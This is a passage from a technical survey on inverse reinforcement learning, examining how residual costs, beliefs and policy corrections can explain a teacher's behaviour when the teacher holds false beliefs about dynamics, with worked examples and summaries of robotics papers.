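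The bottle task shows how easily a learner can encode a belief about consequences as a preference. The supervisor wants the tool to make contact low on the bottle because a bottle pushed near the top may tip over, as some did in the real experiment. But the residual cost penalizes the tool's height above the table. The supervisor's belief is correct here, but someone who wrongly expected a squat, heavy jar to tip over would intervene in the same way, and the learner would infer the same penalty on height.

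### A learned reward on top of a rough one

In that method the base is a policy whose cost is unknown. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, instead start from a known but imperfect reward r_0 and add a learned term r′:

r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r′(s,a,r_0(s,a))

The base reward can be an engineer's rough guess, a formula that a language model wrote, or the output of inverse reinforcement learning. The learner shows a teacher pairs of short clips and asks which is better. It assumes that the more one clip's total reward exceeds the other's, the more likely the teacher is to prefer it, and adjusts r′ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

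If the true reward has a normal distribution around r_0 with variance σ², the most probable residual r′ maximizes the log-likelihood of the choices minus a penalty of r′²/(2σ²). A smaller σ means more confidence in the base reward and a heavier penalty on large corrections. In practice, the researchers replaced the penalty by limiting r′ to values between −1 and 1, and rescaled the base reward to a similar size.

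Adding a learned residual to a base reward made learning much faster than starting without a base reward. In a button-pressing task with a simulated arm, a learner that adjusted an imitation reward directly stalled at 20 per cent success, while one that kept the same reward fixed and learned a residual reached 100 per cent. With 10 per cent of the preference labels wrong, the residual model with an engineer's reward succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.0 per cent for the standard method. With 15 per cent wrong, success fell to 46.0 per cent for the residual model and 2.3 per cent for the standard method.

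The researchers then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95 per cent of trials with the residual method, and in none with the standard method. On an easier pushing task, the success rates at that point were closer, at 95 and 90 per cent. Five volunteers also supplied 400 preferences for a simulated window-opening task, and again the residual version learned faster.

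In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the base reward, so that it rewarded the opposite of the task. A robot trained on this reward alone learned nothing useful, but the residual model still reached 100 per cent because r′ learned to reverse the base reward. A cost residual that can make such a large correction can easily hide a teacher's false belief about the ground. The experiments didn't test for this. In nearly all of them, the teacher was a program that compared the clips by their true reward, so it had no beliefs that could be wrong.

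### A changed cost in place of correct dynamics

*Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) deliberately changes the cost to compensate for a flawed planner. The problem is the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, in that the engineers start out knowing the true cost C. But the robot's planner looks only a few steps ahead, searches locally, doesn't account for its own replanning, and may use the wrong dynamics. The engineers therefore look for a surrogate cost C′ that makes this planner behave well as measured by C.

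The search tests each candidate set of weights for the surrogate by having the planner drive a simulated car with them and scoring the actual drive with the true cost. An evolutionary algorithm uses the scores to propose better weights, and the search stops after 85 candidates.

In one scenario, the car was behind a slow vehicle and planned 5 steps ahead in a 15-step task. Changing lanes had an immediate cost and a benefit beyond the planning horizon, so a car planning with the true cost stayed in its lane. The surrogate penalised driving in the centre of a lane, which made the car change lanes and reduced the true cost of the drive by 86 per cent. Surrogates also reduced the cost by 24 per cent in a scenario where local search missed the best manoeuvre, and by 49 per cent in one where the car did better to wait until another driver had chosen a lane.

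The researchers then added a side wind that the planner's model left out. They searched for new surrogates by driving in the wind, and in all three scenarios the car did about as well as it had without the mismatch. So a suitable cost made up for the dynamics error, even though it was only a weighted sum of a few driving features.

The surrogates are poor guides to what the engineers want. The surrogate for the local-search scenario lowered the penalty for collisions, so anyone reading it as the engineers' values would underestimate how much they cared about crashes. Surrogates may also fail outside the conditions used to find them. In the waiting scenario, surrogates fitted to fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost when the car started elsewhere.

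Jain and colleagues point out that a perfect surrogate always exists in theory, namely the squared distance between the planner's controls and the best possible controls. It is useless in practice because computing it requires already knowing the best controls. It resembles the trivial cost −log π, which is also defined from the behaviour it is meant to reproduce.

*Explicable Policy Search* gives a formula in which a teacher's beliefs enter a reward openly. It considers a drone in a wind that the person watching doesn't know about. The person expects the drone to fly almost straight, and the learner wants to know how surprising each alternative path would look. If π_H is the policy the person expects, the probability they give to a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its actions and transitions. Its logarithm is therefore a sum over steps, and each step contributes

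u(s,a,s′) = log P_T(s′|s,a) + log π_H(a|s)

The learner asks people which of two paths they expected more and uses their answers to estimate a single function, u. It adds u, with a weight λ, to the reward that engineers wrote for the drone. Keeping the engineers' reward separate lets the drone weigh people's expectations against its task. But we can't tell from u alone whether a path looks odd to someone because they expect different physics or because they would choose differently.

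### Correcting the action itself

The last option is to leave the planner unchanged and correct its actions. Early versions added learned corrections to conventional robot controllers. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, the base policy imitates demonstrations, and the correction learns from a reward of 1 for completing the task. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), the base action comes from a person at the controls. In both papers, the correction module takes the base action as an input.

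*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains the correction by imitation, because trial and error on a real robot is slow. An operator takes over when the robot is about to fail. The target for the correction is the operator's action minus the base action, a_h − a_0.

They proved that this goes wrong if the module sees a_0. The error it tries to reduce is

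Δ_a − (a_h − a_0) = (a_0 + Δ_a) − a_h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that chooses the whole action, a_0 + Δ_a, by copying the operator. If the module can represent any function of its inputs, every such policy corresponds to exactly one correction, so the two learning problems have the same solutions. The module receives the base action as an input, so it can cancel that action. It must then learn the operator's entire behaviour from a few takeovers, without benefiting from the base model's skill.

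Their remedy is to hide the base action from the module, which receives only the length of the base model's step, the camera images and the robot's joint positions. They also penalise large corrections, which keeps the correction near zero where nobody has intervened. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the base model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time and the corrected one 95.0 per cent. When the researchers also gave the module the base action, success fell to 40.0 per cent, below the uncorrected model. On a real robot that inserted three kinds of plug into a power strip, two hours of human takeovers raised success from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent, over 30 trials.

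The theorem doesn't fully explain why hiding the base action helps. If the base action a_0 depends only on images and joint positions that the module also receives, the same algebra applies even when a_0 is hidden. A perfectly flexible module could still work out the base action and cancel it. Hiding it probably helps because a small network can easily copy an input with its sign reversed, but can't recompute a large model's action from camera images.

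In imitation by reward, the same ability to cancel the base was useful because it let the residual reward model recover from a reversed base reward. Its value depends on whether the base is worth keeping and whether there are enough data to replace it.

*Res-HIL* (2026) combines the two approaches in a reinforcement learning system, using human interventions to find corrections where the base policy fails. None of these policy corrections contains a cost or a belief. If an operator moves a gripper to the left, the correction is the same whether they wanted something else, expected the object to slip, or knew that the camera was misaligned.

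### Three explanations of one detour

In the two-route example, the learner starts with the right costs, 1 for the short route and 5 for the detour, and correctly assigns zero probability to a fall. It predicts that a soft-optimal teacher takes the short route about 98 per cent of the time. The teacher actually behaves as if the short route cost 29.3 more than the detour, rather than 4 less, so a correction has to make up the difference of 33.3.

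A dynamics residual fitted to outcomes is zero here because the learner's model of the world is already right. A belief residual fitted to the teacher's actions can raise the believed chance of a fall from 0 to 1/3, which adds 100/3 (about 33.3) to the expected cost of the short route. A cost residual can add the same amount directly to the cost of walking that route. When there are two routes, a policy residual changes the odds of choosing one over the other, and multiplying the odds of the detour by e^33.3 also produces the observed behaviour.

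Each of the three fits perfectly on its own, and so does any mixture. If u is the change in the believed probability of a fall, v the addition to the cost and w the addition to the logarithm of the odds, the behaviour requires only that

100u + v + w = 33.3

### How penalties assign the blame

Most learners choose among such solutions by penalising large residuals. Suppose a researcher expects residuals of typical sizes σ_u, σ_v and σ_w, and models each as normally distributed around zero. The most probable combination minimises

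(u/σ_u)² + (v/σ_v)² + (w/σ_w)²

subject to the equation above. Each residual then explains a share of the 33.3 in proportion to the square of its typical effect, which is 100σ_u for the belief, σ_v for the cost and σ_w for the policy.

In the table, σ_w is always 1. The last two columns give the route the learner takes when it plans with the inferred cost and the true dynamics. The short route is safe under the true dynamics.

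| Expected size of belief error | Expected size of cost error | Inferred chance of a fall | Inferred cost of short route | Route if detour costs 5 | Route if detour costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.329 | 1.3 | Short | Short |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.166 | 17.6 | Detour | Short |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.001 | 34.2 | Detour | Detour |

The teacher behaves identically in all three rows, and the learner explains that behaviour perfectly each time. Only the researcher's expectations differ, and they determine whether the learner discovers that the short route has a low cost or concludes that the teacher strongly dislikes it.

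A researcher can make this choice by accident, for example by giving all three residuals the same penalty in order to be neutral. If beliefs are recorded as probabilities between 0 and 1, equal penalties assign more than 99.9 per cent of the 33.3 to the false belief, because a small change in probability has a large effect. If beliefs are recorded in percentage points, each residual gets exactly a third, and the inferred cost of the short route is 12.1. Penalising absolute sizes instead of squares usually assigns the whole 33.3 to one residual, which looks like a clear finding but also depends on the units.

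Pronovost and colleagues show a related effect in robots that learn from emergency stops. In a simulated landing task, the supervisor pressed the stop when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The craft could avoid every stop by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. An existing method that favours random actions learned to stay in the air. Their method, which penalises departures from a prior policy that already encoded some knowledge of landing, completed the task.

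They also proved that as the penalty becomes very weak, the robot first restricts itself to behaviour that avoids stops, provided that some policy avoids them all. Within that range, it acts as a soft-optimal planner with the cost −log π_0(a|s). The penalty, however small, therefore still determines whatever behaviour the supervisor's signals leave open.

Methods with a single residual make this choice in advance. *MEReQ* has no belief term, so any false belief the teacher holds is absorbed into the cost. The method of Guo and colleagues has neither a belief term nor a cost term, so the whole correction goes into the action. With a large λ, the accuracy prior of Wei and colleagues also favours explaining the teacher's behaviour by the cost rather than by false beliefs.

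### Imitation and intent

A policy residual is often enough for a robot that has to imitate its teacher in the same place and with the same equipment. It needs no simulator or model of the teacher, and a wrong explanation of the teacher's behavior does no harm while conditions stay the same. But it corrects only the decisions it has data for.

Suppose an earlier fork leads either to the junction with the two routes or to a third road that costs 3. The teacher would take the detour at the junction, at an expected cost of 5, so they choose the third road. A learner with the cost residual also predicts a cost of 5 from the junction onward and makes the same choice, even though it has never seen the fork before. A learner with a policy residual at the junction still uses the original planner everywhere else, so it heads for the junction with a predicted cost of 1 and then takes the detour because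 of the correction. A cost residual is therefore better for imitation in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, as long as the dynamics and the teacher's beliefs stay the same.

Neither is suitable for inferring what the teacher wants if the teacher may be mistaken. That requires a belief residual, which the learner fits to the teacher's actions and removes before planning. In the two-route example, this learner infers a cost of 1 for the short route and takes it, as the teacher would have done with correct information. The model can also keep a cost residual to represent real preferences that the base cost leaves out, but the learner then needs something other than the fit to the teacher's actions to decide how large each residual should be.

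## Fitting a cost by the optimality residual

An optimality residual measures how much a demonstration violates the equations that an optimal trajectory satisfies. It differs from the residuals in the previous section, which were corrections that a learner adds to a model. Control engineers fit a cost by inserting the demonstration into the equations and choosing the cost weights that make the violation smallest. This requires no planning, whereas most methods so far solve a planning problem for every cost they try.

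### The equations of an optimal trajectory

Suppose the state x_t and the control (or action) u_t fully determine the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The cost is the sum over time of θ·φ(x_t, u_t), with known features φ and unknown weights θ. If a trajectory is optimal and the controls are unrestricted, a small change to any control leaves the total cost unchanged to first order.

A change in one control also shifts every later state, so the equations have to keep account of later costs. They do this with the costate λ_t, the rate at which the remaining cost rises with x_t. It is the slope of the cost-to-go J. Two stationarity conditions then hold at each step:

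θ·∂φ/∂u_t + λ_{t+1}·∂f/∂u_t = 0

θ·∂φ/∂x_t + λ_{t+1}·∂f/∂x_t − λ_t = 0

In the first equation, the immediate cost of slightly increasing the control balances its effect on later costs. The second equation computes each costate from the next one, working backwards from the end of the task, where the costate is zero because no cost remains.

Once the learner inserts the recorded states and controls, every derivative becomes a number. Only the weights and costates are still unknown, and the equations are linear in them. If z is the vector of these unknowns and M is the matrix of their coefficients, the optimality residual is Mz. The learner minimises ‖Mz‖², which is a least-squares problem.

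The learner must also fix the scale of the weights. Otherwise, setting all weights and costates to zero makes the residual zero for any demonstration, and multiplying a solution by any number gives another solution. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) makes the weights add up to 1. Another common choice is to set one weight to 1. If the learner knows that this weight is positive, this choice also rules out the cost with every sign reversed, which would satisfy the same equations but make the demonstration the worst choice instead of the best.

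Jin and colleagues trace the approach to a 2011 paper by Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd. In 2013, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl published a continuous-time version in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*. Their learner finds the best costates by solving a single Riccati equation, the standard equation for control problems with quadratic costs, and then fits the weights by least squares.

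Johnson and colleagues compared the new method with three methods that plan repeatedly, on a linear system, a unicycle and an elastic rod held at both ends. Over 50 trials per system, the new method took 1 to 4 seconds on average, and the others took 9 to 448. Its error in the weights was below 0.0001, compared with 0.03 to 0.97 for the others. The demonstrations in these trials were perfectly optimal and free of noise. They also tested true costs that contained a term missing from the learner's features, but left inaccurate dynamics to future work.

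Those dynamics matter because f is the learner's model of the world, which the learner takes as given. Reddy and colleagues' soft Bellman penalty also measures violations of an optimality condition, but they treat the teacher's model as unknown and estimate it.

### A perfect fit with the wrong cost

A one-step example shows what happens if the teacher assumes a different f. A trolley stands at distance x from a mark, and a push u moves it to x' = x + b·u. The cost is x'² + w·u², where the first term penalizes distance from the mark and the second penalizes effort, with weight w. The weight on x'² is fixed at 1 to set the scale of the cost.

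A teacher who believes that pushes have strength b_T chooses

u = −b_T·x / (b_T² + w)

Let the true strength be b = 1, the believed strength 0.5 and the true weight w = 1. From x = 1, the teacher pushes with u = −0.4 and expects the trolley to stop at 0.8, but it stops at 0.6.

A learner that assumes b = 1 uses the stationarity condition x' + w·u = 0 (after dividing by 2). The recorded values give 0.6 − 0.4w = 0, so the learner infers w = 1.5, with an optimality residual of exactly zero. Every other starting point also gives 1.5, because the teacher's push is always −0.4x and the trolley always stops at 0.6x. The learner therefore fits every demonstration exactly but overestimates the teacher's weight on effort by half.

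For any true strength and any belief, the inferred weight is

w' = (b/b_T)·w + b·(b_T − b)

The apparent weight equals w when the teacher's belief is correct. Opposite errors in that belief can produce the same apparent weight. A teacher who thinks pushes are twice as strong as they are (b_T = 2) also chooses −0.4 and appears to have a weight of 1.5.

A learner that knows the teacher's belief can recover the right weight only if it evaluates the condition on the path the teacher planned. With b = 0.5 and the expected position of 0.8, the condition is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.4w = 0, which gives w = 1. If the learner uses the same belief with the recorded position of 0.6, it gets w = 0.75.

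Some false beliefs do leave a residual, and so can be detected, because they lead to behaviour that no permitted cost explains. Suppose the teacher hardly minds effort, with w = 0.1, but still believes that b is 0.5. The push is then −1.43, and the trolley overshoots the mark and stops at −0.43. To explain this, a learner with b = 1 would need a weight of −0.3, as if the teacher enjoyed effort. If the learner allows only weights of zero or more, its best fit is w = 0, which leaves a residual of −0.43.

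### How an extra weight can hide the error

A longer task gives the learner more equations to satisfy with the same weights. Let the teacher push twice, with cost x_1² + x_2² + w·(u_0² + u_1²), and plan again after seeing where the first push took the trolley. With w = 1 and a believed strength of 0.5, the teacher starts at 1 and pushes −0.621 and then −0.152, so the trolley goes to 0.379 and then to 0.228. For a learner with b = 1, the conditions are

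x_1 + x_2 + w·u_0 = 0

x_2 + w·u_1 = 0

The first requires w = 0.98 and the second w = 1.5, so no single weight satisfies both. The learner might add the squared final position, x_2², as a feature with its own weight q. The table compares the results.

| Task | Weights the learner fits | Result | True values | Size of the optimality residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One push | w | w = 1.5 | w = 1 | 0 |
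| Two pushes | w | w = 1.01 | w = 1 | 0.077 |
| Two pushes | w and q | w = 0.81, q = 0.54 | w = 1, q = 1 | 0 |

The fit that leaves a residual has by far the most accurate cost, partly by luck, because the errors from the two pushes cancel almost completely. But it shows that a smaller residual need not mean a better cost, and that a learner can remove the evidence of a false belief by adding features until no residual remains.

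Jin and colleagues developed a test of whether the equations determine the weights. It also works when the learner sees only part of a trajectory. They eliminate every costate except the last, which represents the unseen future. With r features and n state variables, this leaves r + n unknowns. If the coefficient matrix has rank r + n − 1, there is exactly one solution up to scale. A lower rank means several costs fit, and more observations may help. A rank of r + n means no cost built from these features satisfies the equations, possibly because a feature is missing. Noise makes the rank hard to measure, so in practice they compare the matrix's two smallest singular values.

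In a simulated linear task of 100 steps, their method found the true weights, (0.507, 0.845, 0.169), after about 20 observed steps, wherever the recording began. If the recording started at step 6 or later, earlier methods that ignored the steps after the recording gave (0.018, −0.382, 0.924) and corrected this only when the recording reached the end of the task.

The test takes the dynamics as given, though. In the trolley task with one push, it would give a unique solution, w = 1.5. In the task with two pushes and a single effort weight, it would suggest a missing feature, although the learner has all the right features and the teacher has a false belief.

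### Costs that can explain any controller

For linear systems, we can say more exactly when a cost can compensate for a difference in dynamics. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, study an expert who controls one system and a learner who controls another with somewhat different dynamics. The learner looks for a cost whose optimal control rule makes its own system move exactly as the expert's does. The rule has the form u = Kx, where K is a matrix called the gain.

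They proved that a standard quadratic cost, with one term for the state and one for the control, cannot explain every gain that keeps a system stable. In their counterexample, the system has two state variables, the control acts directly only on the first, and the gain responds only to the second. No standard cost makes that gain optimal. But if the cost may also contain a cross term, a product of state and control, it can explain every stabilising gain.

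The cost (u − Kx)² is zero when the controller follows the rule u = Kx and positive otherwise. It expands into a state term, a control term and a cross term, so a cost family with a cross term always includes a cost that merely restates the observed behaviour, like the trivial cost −log π for a soft-optimal teacher. The learner can therefore reach a residual of zero even when the teacher's beliefs are false, provided that the teacher's control rule keeps the real system stable.

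Nguyen and Dao tested this on a simulated power system with three state variables. The expert's cost gave all three a weight of 1 and had no cross terms. On the altered system, the learner matched the required gain to within about 0.000002. Its cost gave the variables weights of 3.15, 1.91 and 0.58, with large cross terms. An earlier method that uses a standard cost missed the gain by 10.8. Not all of that error comes from the standard cost, because the earlier method also missed by 0.74 when the two systems were identical.

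Nguyen and Dao count a cost as equivalent to the expert's if it reproduces the expert's movement, which is a reasonable standard for imitation but not for inferring preferences. They also searched for a single cost that works across many randomly altered systems. The resulting controllers varied less from system to system than controllers based on the expert's true cost, but their average movement was slightly less accurate at the disturbance level used in training.

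### Residuals from constraints, execution and noise

A nonzero residual has several possible causes besides a false belief. One is a constraint the learner doesn't know about. A driver who travels at exactly the speed limit may want to go faster, but a learner that ignores the limit has to attribute that speed to the driver's cost function.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend stationarity to such cases. For a constraint g(x_t) ≤ 0, they add a multiplier μ_t, which measures how much the total cost would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. The conditions are:

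- stationarity, with μ_t·∂g/∂x_t added to the second equation
- g(x_t) ≤ 0, so the trajectory respects the constraint
- μ_t ≥ 0, so loosening the constraint never raises the cost
- μ_t·g(x_t) = 0, so the multiplier can be positive only where the trajectory touches the limit

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) uses these conditions to infer unknown constraints when the cost is known. Each constraint is a straight boundary that the expert does not cross. The learner minimises the violation of the first and last conditions while enforcing the other two. Because the boundary and its multipliers are multiplied together, the learner alternates between them, solving a least-squares problem for one while holding the other fixed. It adds one boundary at a time and stops when the residual no longer falls much.

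In one of their experiments, a simulated robot arm had to follow a path near two invisible walls. The planner assumed that the gripper moves by exactly the distance commanded. The simulator's physics was more complicated, so a second controller steered the gripper close to the planned points. The executed movements were no longer optimal under the planner's model and, as expected, left a larger residual than the planned movements. Papadimitriou and Li still inferred the walls effectively, even from a single demonstration.

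In this experiment the learner used the same simplified dynamics as the planner and was given the cost function. The larger residual came from the difference between the planned and executed paths, and the walls clearly affected the path in both cases. Inference is harder when the learner assumes different dynamics from the teacher, and the residual may then be zero, as in the trolley example.

Recording noise is another cause, and it also biases the weights. For example, suppose a teacher with correct beliefs and w = 1 starts half the time at 1 and half at −1. Its pushes are −0.5 and 0.5, so the trolley always stops halfway to the mark. The instruments record positions exactly but add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each push. The least-squares weight is the average of −x'·u divided by the average of u². The noise leaves the first average at 0.25 but raises the second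 from 0.25 to 0.3125, so the learner infers w = 0.8, however many demonstrations it has. If it instead chose the weight whose predicted pushes were closest to the recorded ones, the errors would average out and it would find w = 1.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, take this second approach without repeated planning. They cite several studies in which even a little noise led the usual KKT method to completely different weights, and conclude that nobody should use it in its current form. Their learner searches simultaneously for the weights, the multipliers and a new trajectory. It requires the new trajectory to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly and keeps it as close as possible to the recorded one. The mismatch is then measured as a distance between the two trajectories, in units such as degrees,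 instead of as a violation of the optimality conditions.

The method was tested on a simulated two-jointed arm reaching for a target, with a cost of five terms, including joint speed and torque. The noise in the recorded joint angles ranged from 0.1 to 10 degrees. The method took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for a version that planned repeatedly. It recovered the weights of the terms well at most noise levels. At some levels, the recovered weights were wrong but still produced the right movement, because terms such as joint speed and jerk affect the movement in similar ways.

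The method of Bečanović and colleagues handles noise but not false beliefs, and their simulations included no false beliefs. The optimality conditions still include the learner's dynamics. In the trolley example, the trajectory for w = 1.5 satisfies these conditions exactly and matches the recording, so this method would also wrongly infer w = 1.5 with a perfect fit.

### Low confidence as a warning

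Although a good fit proves little, a bad one is informative. If no available cost explains what a person does, something in the learner's model is wrong, and the learner should be careful about drawing conclusions. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this idea into the trajectory model that Jonnavittula and Losey also use, with the cost written as a weighted sum of features:

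P(ξ) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ))

Φ(ξ) denotes the feature totals of trajectory ξ. Many methods fix β, the person's reliability, in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights θ and call it situational confidence. If β is low for every θ, the demonstration looks almost random whichever cost the learner assumes.

The scale of the weights has to be fixed here too, because doubling θ and halving β leaves the probabilities the same. They therefore restrict θ to length 1. Their learner considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compares each demonstration with 1,500 alternative trajectories.

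Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The learner had features for the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop, but not for the distance from the person's body. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the learner inferred the correct weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, the learner assigned about equal probability to all the weights and put most of the probability on the lowest values of β, which is the intended warning that a feature is missing.

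Two further tests showed where the method fails. When the person started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the learner wrongly inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the learner had a feature for this. The best trajectory under that feature drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked poor, and the learner found the right weights only by combining all 12.

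Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The learner calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its features. If the person pushed much harder than that, or largely in another direction, the push was probably meant to correct something other than those features, so the learner changes its weights less. In recorded pushes from 12 more people, the estimated confidence was significantly higher when the learner's features included the one the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

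A study with 12 participants compared this learner with a baseline that gave every correction equal weight. When participants corrected something outside the learner's features, this learner ended up closer to the desired movement than the baseline did (p = 0.001). When they corrected a known feature, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this learner (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot did the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. The method prevents some incorrect learning, but the robot still can't learn a preference that it has no feature for.

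Bobu and colleagues name two limits that matter when the teacher is mistaken. With a flexible enough set of costs, some cost will explain almost any single demonstration, so the learner may need many varied demonstrations before its confidence drops. The learner also can't tell from low confidence alone whether it lacks the right cost or has the wrong model of how the person chooses.

Both limits appear in the example of the short route and the detour. Suppose the learner's only feature is the ordinary cost of walking, 1 for the short route and 5 for the detour, and the feature's weight must be positive. A teacher who always takes the detour fits best with β = 0, which is a clear warning. But the warning is the same whether the teacher fears a fall that can't happen or enjoys the view. If the learner then adds a separate cost for the short route, it can explain every trip, and its confidence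 becomes high for either teacher.

Low confidence is therefore most useful as a reason to stop and ask. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for robots that work jointly with a person, and suggest that assistive robots ignore corrections they can't explain. Adding features until confidence recovers is safe only if the learner has another reason to think the teacher's beliefs are correct.

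## What demonstrations cannot separate, and which further evidence can

More data alone may not settle what a good fit leaves open. Even if a learner has enough demonstrations to determine a soft-optimal teacher's exact choice probabilities in every state, the inferences it can draw from them still depend on its prior information about the teacher's beliefs and way of planning.

### When only the cost is unknown

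In the easiest case, the teacher's beliefs are correct and the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. Cao and colleagues showed that the costs that fit the behaviour then form a family with one free number v(s) for each state. Changing all these numbers by the same amount only adds a constant to the cost, which never affects behaviour. Other changes alter what the learner would do under different dynamics.

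Econometricians often fix the free numbers with an anchor action, an action in each state whose cost the researcher assumes to know. If a_s is the anchor in state s, the formula for the family gives one equation per state:

v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a_s) v(s′) = c(s,a_s) + log π(a_s|s)

With n states, these are n linear equations in n unknowns, with exactly one solution when γ is below 1. That solution determines the costs of all other actions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers in which the anchor is the option to stop reading, with its payoff set to zero. They also warn that a wrong anchor can't be detected from the data, because the model still fits every choice perfectly. Its costs are then wrong, and its predictions for a changed environment may be wrong too.

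A deadline can replace the anchor, because people choose differently as the end of a task approaches, and these differences help separate immediate costs from later ones. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour before a deadline determines the cost up to a constant under four conditions. The cost must not change over time, the learner must know the cost of each final state, every state must be reachable from the start in the same number of steps, and different action sequences must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

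If all final states cost the same, the teacher's last choice before a deadline depends only on the immediate costs c(s,a), so false beliefs about what happens next cannot distort it. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. For example, a driver who parks at the end of a trip still cares whether the handbrake holds.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

In a problem with 10 states and four actions, the policy has 30 free numbers, the cost has 40 and the teacher's model P_T has 360. Each of the 40 state–action pairs in the model has ten probabilities that add up to 1, so nine of them are free. Rawat and Rust use a similar count to show that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences, beliefs and discount factor.

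The observed behaviour is consistent with any belief P_T about the dynamics. Substituting P_T for P in the formula for the family gives a cost under which a teacher who held that belief would behave exactly as observed. Without further evidence, the learner therefore cannot tell a dynamics residual, P_T − P, from a cost residual. Economists avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations.

### When the planner is unknown too

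So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the teacher turns a cost and a set of beliefs into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption as well. In their model, a planner turns a reward function directly into a policy, so it contains all the person's biases, limits and false beliefs. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

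They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any observed policy, some planner returns that policy whatever the reward, so behaviour rules out no reward. They also note that earlier work by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the learner follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

Three of the compatible pairs are plainly absurd. In terms of costs, they are:

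- a planner that always returns the observed behaviour, with a cost of zero for everything
- a planner that minimises only the immediate cost, with a cost of 0 for the action the teacher takes and 1 for every other action
- a planner that maximises the immediate cost, with a cost of 1 for the action the teacher takes and 0 for every other action

For the teacher who takes the detour, the first pair describes someone who wants nothing and takes it anyway. The second describes someone who wants to take the detour for its own sake, and the third describes someone who hates the detour and always does what they hate. The true pair can be reversed in the same way. If the sign of the true cost is flipped and the planner seeks what the real one avoids, the behaviour stays the same.

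Preferring the simplest explanation would not let the learner rule out the absurd pairs. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy alone. A program can construct each absurd pair from the policy with a few extra instructions, so these pairs are among the shortest. The mirror image differs from the true pair only by two changes of sign, so the two have nearly the same length.

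They also argue that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details.

This last step is a conjecture, and the rest of the argument depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could express the true pair in a single character. But the mirror image alone is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity, because in any ordinary language a learner that prefers short explanations has almost no reason to conclude that the teacher wants an outcome rather than its opposite.

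### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions about the planner and the reward, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. They cite as a promising attempt a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the data.

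The second algorithm of Shah and colleagues works in this way. It did well when its planner started near optimality and failed almost completely otherwise. The algorithm therefore needed the modest assumption that the teacher is roughly optimal. That assumption was mostly enough for the 12 simulated teachers, all of which pursued their goals more or less competently.

Steinhardt and Evans give another favourable case in an essay on misspecified models. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or wait, and finishing later is slightly worse. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day. A learner that assumes noisy optimality becomes very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she does the task, this learner attributes the episode to noise and returns to roughly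 its initial estimate of how much she cares. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

The two-route example is harder. If the learner assumes that the teacher acts almost rationally on their beliefs, it can rule out a teacher who wants nothing and one who seeks what they hate. It cannot rule out a teacher who likes the detour for its own sake, because taking the detour is then perfectly rational. The assumption also doesn't determine x and q separately in the equation x + 100q = 34.3, where x is the cost of walking the short route and q is the teacher's estimate of the chance of a fall.

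A second assumption could fix x, and therefore q. For example, the learner could assume that the cost of a walk depends only on its length. But if the short route is muddy and the teacher dislikes mud, the learner will mistake that dislike for a fear of falling. General assumptions about rationality are not enough here. The learner needs an assumption specifically about x or q, and if it is wrong, the learner can't detect the error from the teacher's behaviour.

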